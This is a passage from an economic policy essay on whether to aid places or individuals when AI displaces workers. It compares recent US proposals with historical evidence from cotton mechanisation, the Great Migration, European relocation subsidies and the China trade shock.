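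The approach is demanding because officials must work out what is wrong with each place. Hall liked the regional wage subsidy because it requires a government to know only where joblessness is high. Rivlin, however, thought that stronger incentives to work would not solve deep local problems, and that the few American programmes to succeed had involved local schools, businesses and politicians. Austin and colleagues cite two studies that found cohesion policy ineffective and one that found modest gains, which were larger in the EU's richer countries.

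### What an address reveals

Imagine two workers who each report an income of $30,000, one in a thriving city and the other in a distressed county. The tax authority wants to help people who can't earn much, but it can see only what they did earn. Suppose that nine in ten people reporting $30,000 in the county have no better job open to them, compared with four in ten in the city. The other six in the city have chosen short hours, are between contracts, or have just started careers that will soon pay twice as much.

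If the authority gives $1,000 to everyone earning $30,000, $400 of every $1,000 it spends in the city reaches the people it wants to help, compared with $900 in the county. It therefore has a reason to pay the county worker more, even though it doesn't know whether either worker is one of those people. The address is also hard to fake. A well-paid person can qualify for income-tested aid by working less, but would have to live in the county to get the local supplement.

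Gaubert, Kline and Yagan (2021), in *Place-Based Redistribution*, showed that whether this reasoning holds depends on why high earners live elsewhere. If they would avoid the county even on a low income, because they care more about what the city offers, the authority can learn something from an address that it can't learn from income. If they live in the city only because they can afford it, the address may add no information, and a well-designed income tax can handle the redistribution alone.

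The supplement also reduces tax revenue when people move to lower-paying jobs to get it. If someone leaves a $50,000 job in the city for a $42,000 job in the county, the government pays the supplement and loses the tax on $8,000 of earnings. In their model, starting from a tax system that ignores location, a small transfer to distressed places is worthwhile if the gain from helping poorer people exceeds the tax lost through such moves.

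In a 2024 revision of their paper, Gaubert and colleagues estimate how large the transfer should be. For poor city neighbourhoods like those in the federal Empowerment Zones, which subsidise the wages of residents who work locally, the best average transfer was $3,143 a year. It rose to $7,655 if people were half as likely to move in response, and fell to −$383, a small tax on living there, if they were twice as likely. In poor rural areas, where people move less, the typical resident would get a sizable tax advantage.

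These figures rest on assumptions about how strongly people prefer one place to another. Davis and Gregory's *Place-Based Redistribution in Location Choice Models* shows that data on where people live cannot establish how strong these preferences are, so it cannot identify the best policy either. Their method for filling the gap still allows a government to redistribute between different types of people, which is the main purpose of the transfers here, but the dollar amounts look doubtful.

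The two workers may also have different needs despite their equal incomes. The county worker may have to buy asthma medicine because of pollution, or replace stolen goods. Low prices, however, are a weak reason to favour the county. Money buys more there, but the city worker pays more rent and so is poorer in practice. In the 2021 version of the model, these two effects cancel out when *γ* = 1, and the city worker has the better claim when *γ* is higher.

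Many people seem to favour directing aid to distressed places. In a 2020 online survey, Gaubert and colleagues asked 1,070 Americans to choose among three tax credits that cost the same. One gave $1 to every poor family, one gave $100 to poor families in distressed neighbourhoods, and one gave $100 to poor families in thriving neighbourhoods. About half chose the credit for distressed neighbourhoods, and a quarter chose each of the others. Their most common reason was that poor families there are worse off because of crime, pollution and bad schools. The sample was not representative, and respondents had to assume that nobody would move or work less.

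The argument that an address signals need is weaker for displaced workers, because governments can identify them more accurately from layoff records. An address is more useful for finding people with no such record, such as a school-leaver the plant never hired, but even then it is a rough guide. Austin and colleagues found that the state people live in explains only 1.1% of the variation in their incomes, and their smaller census area explains 6.6%. Most inequality is therefore between people who live near one another. Governments can improve the targeting by drawing smaller zones, but smaller zones are easier to move into, and rents in them rise more.

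### Attachment to place

Some people would rather stay near their parents, friends or church than earn more elsewhere. Suppose a jobless worker would be $8,000 a year better off in a city after paying the rent there, but would need $10,000 a year to make up for leaving. The worker will stay unless a relocation grant is worth more than $2,000 a year. A decent local job would restore the worker's income without the loss of family and friends. Bolton had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote about a sense of place.

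A government can rebuild places that lose jobs without keeping every town going. The economist Alan Blinder said at the Brookings meeting that some people will not move under any circumstances, so policies to help people move do nothing for them. But he warned against trying to keep people in places that are becoming obsolete, such as West Virginia towns where the coal had run out. Another participant, Louise Sheiner, described a possible compromise she had heard from J. D. Vance, who wrote a memoir about his Appalachian family and later became US vice president. Vance thought people were willing to move, but not to places with a very different culture, so he wanted policy to build up an economic centre nearer to them.

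Calculations by Gaubert and colleagues (2024) suggest one reason for taxpayers to help people who prefer to stay where they are. When people are strongly attached to where they live, local aid attracts fewer newcomers and costs less in lost tax revenue, so a government can give more. By the same reasoning, a government should be more cautious about local aid aimed at young people, who are more likely to move to get it.

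## The case for combining the two, and what is proposed for AI

Many people who write about AI and jobs want governments to help both places and people, because each kind of aid can fail without the other. Retraining gets a laid-off worker a job only if some employer is hiring, and a new employer helps only if the worker can reach the job and do it. Derek Kilmer (2026), a former congressman from a timber town in Washington State, argues in *The U.S. economy is booming* that older regional programmes often attracted a big employer and then assumed that local people would get the jobs. In the Equitable Growth paper, Jacob Leibenluft argues that the training programmes with the best results prepare people for particular industries in partnership with employers, and that they work only where those industries need workers.

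### Ways to do both

Leibenluft treats regional aid as a supplement to the higher minimum support he wants for all displaced workers. An insurance clerk laid off in a busy city would get the same national support as a sawmill worker in a town that had lost its only large employer, but only the sawmill worker's town would get money for new industry.

He wants regional programmes even where losses are scattered because they give workers an accessible route to a better job and governments have some practice in running them. This is a weaker argument than the one for rebuilding mill towns, because it makes the region a convenient level for organising training and hiring but doesn't show that a region with scattered losses needs new employers. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, expects technology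 hubs such as Boston to stay economically sound even if they lose more jobs than other places. He would instead concentrate the response to AI on individuals, and expand regional aid for factory and energy towns.

A government can also pay individuals more where jobs are scarce. American unemployment insurance already adds weeks of benefit in states where unemployment is high and rising, but state rates hide local differences, since California's averages Fresno with San Francisco. The government could instead, for example, provide 26 weeks of benefit as standard and 52 weeks in commuting zones with unemployment above 8%. If the length depends on where a worker lives now, a machinist who leaves a depressed town for a city with more jobs could lose 26 weeks of benefit, which is Winnick's complaint about aid that discourages moving. If it depends on where the layoff happened, the machinist keeps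 all 52 weeks after moving, and nobody gains by moving into the depressed town to collect them. The benefit is then portable and still more generous to people from hard-hit areas, but it does not bring employers to the town.

Regional projects can do that if they hire or train displaced workers. Kilmer describes a similar approach on Washington's Olympic Peninsula, where the timber industry has declined and, in some places, the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 is more than 10 percentage points below the national average. Employers there help design community college courses, and local leaders treat childcare and transport as part of the job programme. Kilmer says communities working this way have got people back into jobs, but he gives no figures.

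A hiring condition helps only if the new jobs suit the people who lost the old ones, and a payroll clerk may not want to build houses. Sperling wants the government to fund millions of new jobs in care and education, but he rejects what he calls a "coder-to-care worker" vision in which every displaced worker can or wants to take such a job.

### Aid for everyone, or only for people AI displaces

Leibenluft's universal floor differs from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. The idea dates back to at least 1973, when President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA and paying better unemployment benefits to all workers.

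Sperling asks why, if one person loses a career to automation, another to bankruptcy and a third to imports, only the third should get serious help. An AI-only programme could also favour the better paid. Software developers typically earn over $130,000 and personal financial advisers over $100,000. They might receive generous support while someone who lost a $50,000 job for another reason did not.

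The Goldman Sachs research found that people displaced by technology did worse than other displaced workers, which gives some support for treating them differently. But the Swedish study found wide gaps even among people who lost their jobs in the same closure, so the cause of a job loss is a poor guide to how much help someone needs.

A government can instead target lost pay. Suppose wage insurance pays half of any drop in pay for one year, up to $10,000, the cap that TAA's scheme used. A developer who goes from $130,000 to $90,000 receives $10,000, a quarter of the loss. A clerk who goes from $50,000 to $30,000 also receives $10,000, which is half the loss. Someone who quickly finds a job with equal pay receives nothing. Sperling wants to open wage insurance to displaced workers of all ages, whatever the cause of their job loss.

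Others favour narrower help. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme that could expand as job losses rise. A Brookings article, *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, calls for targeted, adaptive policy instead of sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven. But spending on universal benefits already rises where losses are larger.

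Both kinds of programme miss people who were never hired, whom Sperling calls "the pre-displaced". He cites Stanford research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though other researchers dispute the finding. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, said the data on young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models appeared. If firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, a benefit that requires a layoff will reach few of those affected. Regional training partnerships could reach more of them, because a college can admit a school-leaver without a layoff notice. Senator John Hickenlooper said at the same hearing that he was working on a bill to support such partnerships.

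### Proving that AI caused a job loss

TAA had trouble establishing why workers lost their jobs, even when the cause was imports. Its original 1962 rules required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received.

Job losses are easier to trace to imports than to AI. An investigator can look up how many foreign tyres entered the country and ask a factory's customers whether they switched supplier. By contrast, a bank may buy new AI software, leave vacancies unfilled for a year and then merge two teams. A marketing agency that has never used AI may close because its clients now write their own copy with it. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that does none of their work, and it isn't obvious whether AI displaced those people.

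Employers' explanations are unreliable. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026 and cited a shift to AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that some people saw layoffs like these as a sign of what is coming, and others as "AI washing" to hide earlier over-hiring. Public trackers of AI job losses cannot settle such disputes, because they rely on indirect signs such as layoffs in occupations exposed to AI.

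Policy would also change the reasons employers report for layoffs. If workers receive more after an AI layoff, a firm can help its departing staff by blaming AI. If the firm pays a penalty for replacing people with AI, as several New York bills would require, it has a reason to blame something else.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that it would also set up a research hub in the Labor Department and encourage firms to share data on how they use AI. The bill has co-sponsors from both parties, and Banks and Hickenlooper urged support for it at the July hearing. It was still a bill in September, when Osmonbekov (2026) covered it in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to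 fund jobs*. It would not pay displaced workers, but it would order a study of a rapid retraining programme for them.

Palagashvili suggested going beyond employers' statements by adding occupations to the wage records that firms already file and linking surveys of AI use to data on hiring and pay. Officials could then see whether firms that adopt AI shed clerks faster than similar firms that don't. That would help them judge how large a programme should be, but they still could not tell why a particular clerk lost a job.

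Leibenluft would presume that AI was the cause when workers in designated high-risk occupations lost their jobs, so they would qualify automatically, with little paperwork. This is fast, but some decisions would be wrong. A copywriter whose employer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons would qualify, while a warehouse clerk replaced by AI might not. Leibenluft accepts the first mistake because he thinks helping more displaced workers is worthwhile anyway. A universal floor limits the harm from the second, since the clerk would still receive basic support.

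### The proposals compared

In *AI Disruption Plan*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) call for a national minimum unemployment benefit that expands automatically when layoffs spike, without requiring proof that AI caused them. Their federal wage insurance would require such proof, because it covers people over a certain age who take a lower-paid job "due to AI disruption". They would pay for the plan by taxing investment income more like wages, which they estimate would raise about $40 billion a year.

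Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would instead use new taxes on AI and digital advertising to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026). The largest technology companies would pay the taxes, but people can claim unemployment benefit without showing that AI caused their job loss. Sperling supports the AI Horizon Fund, although he would accept a five-year programme for people displaced by AI as a first step towards universal support.

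A House bill from Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs would tax large AI companies and create jobs in construction, infrastructure, childcare and elder care. Osmonbekov reports that each company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was greater. Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. In the Senate, Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would set up a national board to support training in response to AI.

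Sperling also proposes a redeployment tax credit which, as AI Directory summarises it, would cut a company's taxes if it paid for apprenticeships and training instead of laying people off. The "automation funds" of the 1960s are a precedent. The one at the meatpacker Armour helped workers retrain and relocate. It would be hard to prove that a tax credit worked, however, because the government would have to know which firms would have retrained their workers anyway. IKEA, one of Sperling's own examples, retrained many call-centre workers as interior design advisers without such a credit.

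Brookings sorts ideas like these into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence employers and workers, "buffers" that soften losses, and "shifts" in the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth. A 2025 Illinois law against using AI in place of community college teachers is a brake, and unemployment insurance is a buffer. Brakes and steers act before a layoff, so nobody has to prove what caused it. The framework is useful for organizing the options, but an "all-of-the-above" approach gives little guidance to a government that can't afford everything.

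| Proposal | Who receives the money | What triggers it | Does location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable Growth | Displaced workers, then regions | Job loss for any reason | Yes, for the regional supplement |
| Horwitz and Moller, unemployment benefit | Unemployed workers | Job loss, with more support when layoffs spike | Only if the triggers are local |
| Horwitz and Moller, wage insurance | Older workers who take a pay cut | Pay cut due to AI | No |
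| Kilmer | Training, employers and services in distressed areas | Low local employment | Yes |
| Sperling, redeployment credit | Employers | Training workers instead of laying them off | No |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Workers, jobseekers and communities | Job loss, for the unemployment benefits | Partly, through aid to communities |
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Job-creation programmes | Tax rises with unemployment | No |
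| Brookings framework | Varies by measure | Varies by measure | Partly, through aid to hard-hit regions |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Data collection and research | No payment; mass layoffs trigger disclosure | No |

### Paying for both

A government that promises to help both places and people may fund neither properly. Congress created a TAA for Communities programme in 2009 and had repealed it by 2012, on the grounds that it duplicated another federal agency's work, though that agency's own budget was modest. Unions had long called TAA's aid to workers "burial insurance".

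Suppose a government has $10 billion a year for 2 million displaced workers, or $5,000 each. If it moves a fifth of the money to regional aid, each worker's share falls to $4,000, and 100 regions get $20 million apiece. If a new job costs $50,000 to create, each region gains 400 jobs, which would help a small town a good deal but do little for a city. The regional supplement therefore makes more sense if it goes to a few places. Kilmer defines a distressed community as one where employment among people aged 25 to 54 is at least five points below the national average, which covers about a third of American counties. Aid to all of them could be spread as thinly as the Appalachian Regional Commission's.

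Supporters of combining the two reply that the budget should grow with the problem. Unemployment insurance already works this way, since its spending rises with the number of claims. A trust fund could do the same for other kinds of aid, and Leibenluft suggests financing one partly with taxes on the companies that profit most from AI. But whatever triggers the extra funding has to match its purpose. If a region lost 100,000 jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points, so a tax tied to the national rate would raise almost nothing extra for that region.

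Automatic funding also answers the objection that nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, the November 2026 follow-up to Leibenluft's paper, argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for delay. A benefit that people can claim only after losing a job costs little extra if the losses never come. Regional projects are harder to defend this way, because a government has to choose the places and commit the money before it knows where jobs will be lost. Even a funding formula written into law may never take effect. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration ever implemented it.

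## Whether displaced workers move and whether moving helps

Millions of farm workers left the American South during the twentieth century, many as machines took over their work. Advocates of portable support often hope that displaced workers will follow the jobs, and these workers did, with almost no government help. But economists disagree about how many had lost their work and how many left for something better.

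### How cotton stopped needing its workers

Large cotton plantations relied on sharecroppers, families who lived beside the plot they farmed for the landlord and took a share of the crop as pay. Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, argue that sharecropping suited cotton because it kept workers nearby until the harvest was in, and bad weather could ruin a crop left in the field. Tractors could plough and plant, but no machine on the market could pick cotton, so a landlord who replaced mules with a tractor still needed the families in the autumn.

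Informed observers in the 1920s expected sharecropping to last until someone built a mechanical cotton picker. Whatley (1983) argues in *Labor for the Picking* that the Depression and the New Deal broke it up sooner. The Agricultural Adjustment Act (AAA) of 1933 paid farmers to leave cotton land idle so that prices would rise. The payments made land more valuable but gave tenants no secure claim to the money, so a landlord could gain by replacing them with hired hands. The smaller crop also needed fewer pickers, so letting tenant families go was less risky.

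Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, report that the share of American farms with a tractor rose from 17% to 32% over the decade. They found that federal farm loans and relief spending sped up adoption. Acreage payments probably did too, though that estimate is less precise. Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, cites a calculation that a Mississippi Delta plantation with 750 acres of crops needed 40 families when it used mules and would need 24 with large tractors.

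By 1940 there were 192,000 fewer Black tenants and 150,000 fewer white tenants than in 1930, and Myrdal held the AAA directly responsible for most of the decline. The economist Lee Alston was more doubtful, because tenants had few alternatives in the Depression and a landlord could make them sign over their payments without evicting them. On a group of Arkansas plantations between 1930 and 1937, most sharecroppers kept their position, some wage workers became sharecroppers, and better-off tenants tended to drop to sharecropping. But Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South*, tested the question across the region and found that the AAA played a significant part in displacing sharecroppers of both races, even though the contracts forbade landlords to remove them.

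The AAA is an extreme example of the problem Glaeser and Gottlieb describe, in which property owners capture money sent to a place, although it was never meant as regional aid. Fishback and colleagues summarise other research finding that AAA spending in a county did almost nothing for retail sales and increased the number of people leaving.

International Harvester began commercial production of the mechanical cotton picker in 1948, and growers in California and Arizona bought the machines almost immediately. Delta planters adopted them steadily, while growers in the Southeast hardly used them until about 1960. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse*, put the cost of picking a pound of Delta cotton in 1949 at 11.8 cents by hand and 9.4 cents by machine. In the Southeast, hand picking was still slightly cheaper that year.

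Even where machine picking was cheaper, planters didn't always use it. Until the late 1950s people still did the weeding best, so planters who wanted weeders in June had reason to keep them on for the harvest. Some planters also waited for families to leave on their own before replacing them with machines. One Arkansas company with 50,000 acres did not start machine picking until the late 1950s, more than ten years after a Mississippi plantation had picked its whole crop that way.

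The government then cut cotton work again through the Soil Bank, which paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton from 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964. In 1958 the program took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29% of the area planted in 1956. Growers in Georgia planted only 43% of the cotton acreage they were allowed, compared with 96% in Arizona.

### Did workers leave, or did the work leave them?

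Mae Bertha Carter, a former cotton farm worker, remembered the arrival of mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm." Delta planters told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. Economists call these two accounts push and pull. Machines displaced workers in the push account, while in the pull account workers left for factory wages, an ordinary change of jobs, and growers bought machines because too few people were left to pick.

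Day (1967), in *The Economics of Technological Change and the Demise of the Sharecropper*, argued that new technology pushed workers off farms. He modelled how Delta farms would change their methods each year as new machines and chemicals appeared, and how much labour they would still need. The Delta's large plantations were unusual, so his result may not hold for cotton as a whole. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, studied twelve states and came to the opposite conclusion. They estimated the supply of pickers and the demand for them together, and attributed 79% of the fall in hand picking to higher wages off the farm and 21% to cheaper machines. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, used a similar method and attributed 60% to higher wages and 40% to cheaper machines.

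The real piece rate for picking cotton fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, about twice as fast as the price of cotton. This is hard to reconcile with a labour shortage, because if workers had mostly left for better jobs, growers would have had to pay more to keep the rest. The fall in pay led Grove and Heinicke to redo Peterson and Kislev's estimates for those years. They collected better figures on what picking cost growers, and added two causes that Peterson and Kislev had left out, cotton prices and the government's acreage programmes.

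The estimate starts with the cost of machine picking, which fell by about 4% a year. In the main model, each 1% fall reduced growers' demand for hand picking by about 1.6%, or roughly 6.6% a year. Because some workers accepted lower pay, machines reduced hand picking by slightly less, 5.7% a year. Hand picking fell by 12.3% a year in total, so machines account for 47% of the decline. The table compares this with the other estimates.

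| Estimate | Cheaper machines | Higher pay elsewhere | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev | 21% | 79% | These two causes only |
| Holley | 40% | 60% | These two causes only |
| Grove and Heinicke, with Peterson and Kislev's assumption about yields | 10% | 26% | The whole decline |
| Grove and Heinicke, main model | 47% | 4% | The whole decline |
| Grove and Heinicke, simpler estimate | 56% | −7% | The whole decline |
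| Grove and Heinicke, simpler estimate allowing for shocks in each year | 65% | −4% | The whole decline |

Much of the disagreement is about what the percentages measure. Grove and Heinicke also get a split of about three to one in favour of pull when they adopt Peterson and Kislev's assumption that higher yields attracted pickers but did not increase growers' demand for them. But the two causes together then explain only about a third of the decline, so the 79% figure does not mean that pull accounts for 79% of the workers who left. The assumption about yields is also odd, since a bigger crop needs more picking.

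Grove and Heinicke's own model has problems too. Its machine effect alone implies that pay should have fallen by 30% *a year*, but pay took fifteen years to fall that far. Other forces in the model offset only about half of the implied fall. The problem comes from their very imprecise estimates of how growers and workers respond to pay. The simpler estimates don't rely on these responses, so they are more believable on machines. But they also imply that better pay elsewhere slightly *increased* hand picking, which makes little sense. Grove and Heinicke think this is because states with high wages also had high yields, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

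Push, or falling demand for workers, probably accounts for at least half of the fall in hand picking after 1949, since machines, lower cotton prices and the Soil Bank all reduced the need for pickers. In the wartime 1940s, the pull of better jobs elsewhere seems to have mattered much more. But pickers who lost work did not have to leave the South, so push's share of the fall in picking is not its share of migration. Grove and Heinicke stress that they do not model migration. Heinicke's earlier research attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker.

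Many of the people the machines displaced may have stayed nearby or ended up in small towns, and many of those who went north would have gone anyway. The huge numbers who left are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that *displaced* workers move.

### What the migrants gained

Most of the research on what happened to the migrants concerns Black southerners. Collins (2020), in *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South*, reports that nearly 90% of Black Americans lived in the South in 1910 and fewer than half in 1970. People mostly left when young. Among Black southerners born in the 1920s, the share living outside the region rose by 23 percentage points during the 1940s, when they were in their teens and twenties, and eventually reached 44%. The share never exceeded 23% for any generation of white southerners.

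Collins and Wanamaker matched the 1910 census records of Black men living in the South to their 1930 records, which let them compare migrants with men from the same county, and even their own brothers, who stayed behind. Migrants earned 60 to 70 log points more, or roughly twice as much. Some of the gain came from better occupations and some from higher northern pay for the same occupation. The census did not record earnings in those years, so Collins and Wanamaker inferred pay from occupation, race and region. These men also left before the mechanical cotton picker existed, and many went to factories that were short of labour. Someone who moves after losing a job in a slump may gain much less.

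Moving also harmed migrants in ways that don't show up in their earnings. Collins describes research by Dan Black and colleagues, who used closeness to a railway line to separate the effect of moving from differences between people who moved and people who stayed. Migrants who reached 65 were about 10 percentage points less likely to reach 75 than they would have been if they had stayed. Another study found that men who had moved north were much more likely to be in prison in 1940 than their brothers who had stayed.

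Black migrants from the South competed with Black workers already in the North, because employers there kept most of the better jobs for white workers. Boustan (2009), in *Competition in the Promised Land*, calculated that without the four million people who arrived after 1940, northern Black wages would have been about 7% higher in 1970 and white wages about the same. In separate work, Boustan estimated that each Black arrival in a northern city led more than two white residents to move to the suburbs.

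Migrants' children gained less from the move because northern cities changed as migrants arrived. Derenoncourt (2022), in *Can you move to opportunity*, compared northern cities that received many southern migrants with cities that received few. To separate the effect of migration from whatever made a city attractive, Derenoncourt predicted arrivals from where earlier migrants had settled and from conditions in the southern counties they came from. Cities with more arrivals later spent more on police and imprisoned more Black residents, and Black children who grew up there had poorer chances of rising out of a low-income family. These changes explain about 27% of today's gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the urban North. The result concerns how cities reacted to the migrants, and it doesn't mean that the children would have been better off staying in Mississippi.

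Contacts mattered as much as wages in deciding who moved. Collins reports an estimate by Stuart and Taylor that each new migrant from a southern town led about two more people to follow. Relatives sent back news of jobs and gave newcomers a place to stay. A relocation grant can cover travel but can't easily replace these contacts, so governments that want to help people move may also have to help them find work and housing.

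### Those who stayed

When people leave, those who remain may gain because employers have fewer workers to choose from. Chapel's work on the "great outmigration" suggests that this happened in the first half of the Great Migration, since Southern counties that lost more people between 1910 and 1940 had higher Black wages in 1940, though white wages were no different. After 1949, picking pay fell even though people were still leaving, because demand for pickers was falling faster. Outmigration therefore doesn't reliably protect those left behind, and it protects them least when it follows a collapse in local work.

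The historian Robert Margo found that better-schooled Black men were more likely to go north, so the South lost more of the people best able to find other work. The old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the United States, and Grove and Heinicke suspect this is partly because some displaced pickers never left.

In 1967 a commission appointed by President Johnson published *The People Left Behind*, which counted about 14 million poor people in rural America. The commission thought that neglect of the countryside had contributed to urban problems, because people moved to cities without the skills or schooling to find work. Day also worried that the mechanical picker might just replace rural poverty with urban poverty.

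The federal government helped fund the research that made machine picking possible, and its acreage programmes eliminated more of the work. But farm workers got nothing like Trade Adjustment Assistance, and proposals to retrain or relocate them failed.

### Two small experiments of the 1960s

Congress tried regional aid with the Area Redevelopment Act of 1961, which funded low-interest loans to businesses, public works and some training in areas with high unemployment or very low incomes. It authorised $394 million over four years, and about a thousand counties qualified. Divided evenly, that is less than $400,000 per county over the four years, enough for only a small factory. In June 1963, the day after President Kennedy's televised speech on civil rights, the House narrowly voted down more money for the programme, with southern Democrats among those who turned against it. Congress replaced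 it in 1965 with the Economic Development Administration, which still exists.

A larger budget might not have helped many former sharecroppers. Textile mills were the South's main industrial employers, and they hired very few Black workers before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A subsidised mill in a cotton county would have raised local employment and still left the people the cotton picker had displaced without work. Place-based policy has this problem wherever employers don't want to hire the workers who lost the old jobs, although a hiring condition on the subsidy would have solved part of it in the South.

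In 1963 Congress allowed the Labor Department to test paying unemployed workers to move, and from 1965 the department ran projects in a number of states. Staff found a worker a job in another town, then gave or lent money for the journey and the first weeks there. Some projects also helped with housing, providing a little of the help that migrants could get from relatives who had already moved. The projects moved thousands of people, and a substantial minority of them later returned home. By comparison, more than a million Black southerners left the region at their own expense during the 1960s.

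The projects' effects are hard to judge because the participants were willing to move, and such people often do better than their neighbours anyway. The projects were also too short and too small to show whether a national programme would have changed much.

### Paid moves and forced moves

Later researchers found better ways to separate the effect of moving from existing differences between people who move and people who stay. Germany pays relocation costs for unemployed people who take a job too far away for a daily commute. Some local employment offices hand out this money much more freely than others, and Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2017), in *The return to labor market mobility*, used these differences to estimate the effect of moving. Unemployed people who received the money found better-paid and more stable jobs than similar people who did not. Most of the benefit seems to have come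 from searching a wider area, which gave people a better chance of finding a job that suited them.

*The Intended and Unintended Effects of Promoting Labor Market Mobility* (2023), by the same three economists, examines the effects on everyone offered help to move, including those who never do. It compares jobseekers on either side of the borders between employment office districts. Where offices promoted the mobility programme more, people applied for more distant jobs and some took them. But they also applied for fewer local jobs, and overall they took longer to find work and earned less.

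Suppose someone sends ten job applications a month, each with a 5% chance of success. They have about a 40% chance of getting at least one job. If four of those applications go to distant employers instead, with a 2% chance each, the overall chance drops to about 32%. Someone who does get a distant job may be very happy with it, and counts as a success in the first study. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they support paying for a move once someone has an offer rather than urging everyone to look further away.

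Sweden went further than Germany. From the late 1950s, its Labour Market Board paid unemployed people to move to growing industrial areas. Westerlund (1998) found in *Internal Migration in Sweden* that the grants had no clear effect on how many people moved between regions. If that is right, much of the money went to people who would have moved anyway, though it may still have been fair to compensate them.

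*The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) follows families from a fishing town on the Icelandic island of Heimaey for decades after a volcanic eruption in January 1973. The whole town had to evacuate, and lava and ash destroyed about a third of the houses. The government compensated the owners. Which houses survived was largely a matter of luck, and families who had lost theirs were much less likely to go back than the others.

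Moving led people who were under 25 at the time of the eruption to stay in school for years longer and earn much more over their lifetimes. Their parents ended up slightly worse off. Heimaey was a fairly rich town, so the young did not gain simply by leaving a poor one. The three economists think that a fishing town suits people who are good at fishing but wastes the talents of a child who would have made a good lawyer.

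None of these families had lost a job, and they had cash from the government and a town to return to, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a mill closure. The difference between generations probably does carry over. A 50-year-old who refuses to move may be judging their own interests correctly, while their children lose by it. Measuring a programme only by displaced workers' earnings would miss the main benefit, which is the gain to their children.

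### Why people move less now

Americans now move between counties much less often than they did when the cotton pickers left. Ageing explains some of the decline, because older people move less, but young people also move less than they used to.

Housing is a large part of the explanation. Ganong and Shoag (2017), in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, compared what lawyers and janitors gain by moving from the Deep South to the New York area. In 1960 both came out well ahead after paying for housing. By 2010 the lawyer still did, but higher rent cancelled out the janitor's extra pay. Ganong and Shoag trace much of the change to rules that limit building in rich places, the same restriction that worried Glaeser and Gottlieb. Portable support therefore does less for a low-paid worker now than it would have in 1960.

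Cheap housing also keeps people where they are. When work disappears, less-educated workers are especially likely to stay. Notowidigdo (2020), in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, argues that they lose less by staying than their wages suggest, so their staying need not mean that they find it harder to move. House prices and rents fall in a slump, which matters most to people who spend a large part of their income on housing, and government benefits replace some of the lost pay. On this account, staying is a reasonable choice for many of these workers, at least if they rent.

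Family ties make people in declining places less likely to leave over time. *Local Ties in Spatial Equilibrium* (Zabek 2024) finds that people who live in a depressed American town were probably born there, because those with weaker ties have already left and few outsiders have replaced them. When the next employer closes, even fewer people leave, so pay has to fall further. Zabek also concludes that aid to such places distorts where people live less, because hardly anyone wants to move in to collect it. In the capitalization model, this is the case where people are attached to a place and *m* is low. The finding strengthens the argument for local aid in places that have been declining for a long time, but much less so in a city that has only just started to lose jobs.

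The farm case therefore applies best to the young and the well educated, who still move, and poorly to most other displaced workers. Sharecroppers lived in cabins their landlords owned, so they usually lost their homes along with their work and had no house to sell at a loss. Northern factories hired people with little schooling and paid them about twice as much. A machinist laid off in Ohio today may own a house that has lost value as the town declined, and may be unable to afford cities with better pay. Few people left the American areas that Chinese imports hit hardest, even after years of poor job prospects.

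Office workers whose jobs AI can do are more likely to have a degree, so more of them may be willing to move. But many sharecroppers could see that Chicago paid better than Mississippi. A claims clerk already in Chicago has no such obvious destination, and may do better by changing occupation than by moving.

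## Whether displaced workers recover when their region does

Many displaced workers stay where they are, so it matters whether they share in a local recovery. Ordinary statistics cannot show this because they count the jobs and residents in a place without tracking individuals. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses records that track both American areas that competed with Chinese imports and the people who worked in their factories.

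### Measuring the China shock

Chinese goods met 0.7% of American demand for manufactures in 1991, 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007. Their share grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the imports especially hurt American makers of textiles, furniture and home electronics. Economists call this episode the China shock. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing jobs to it.

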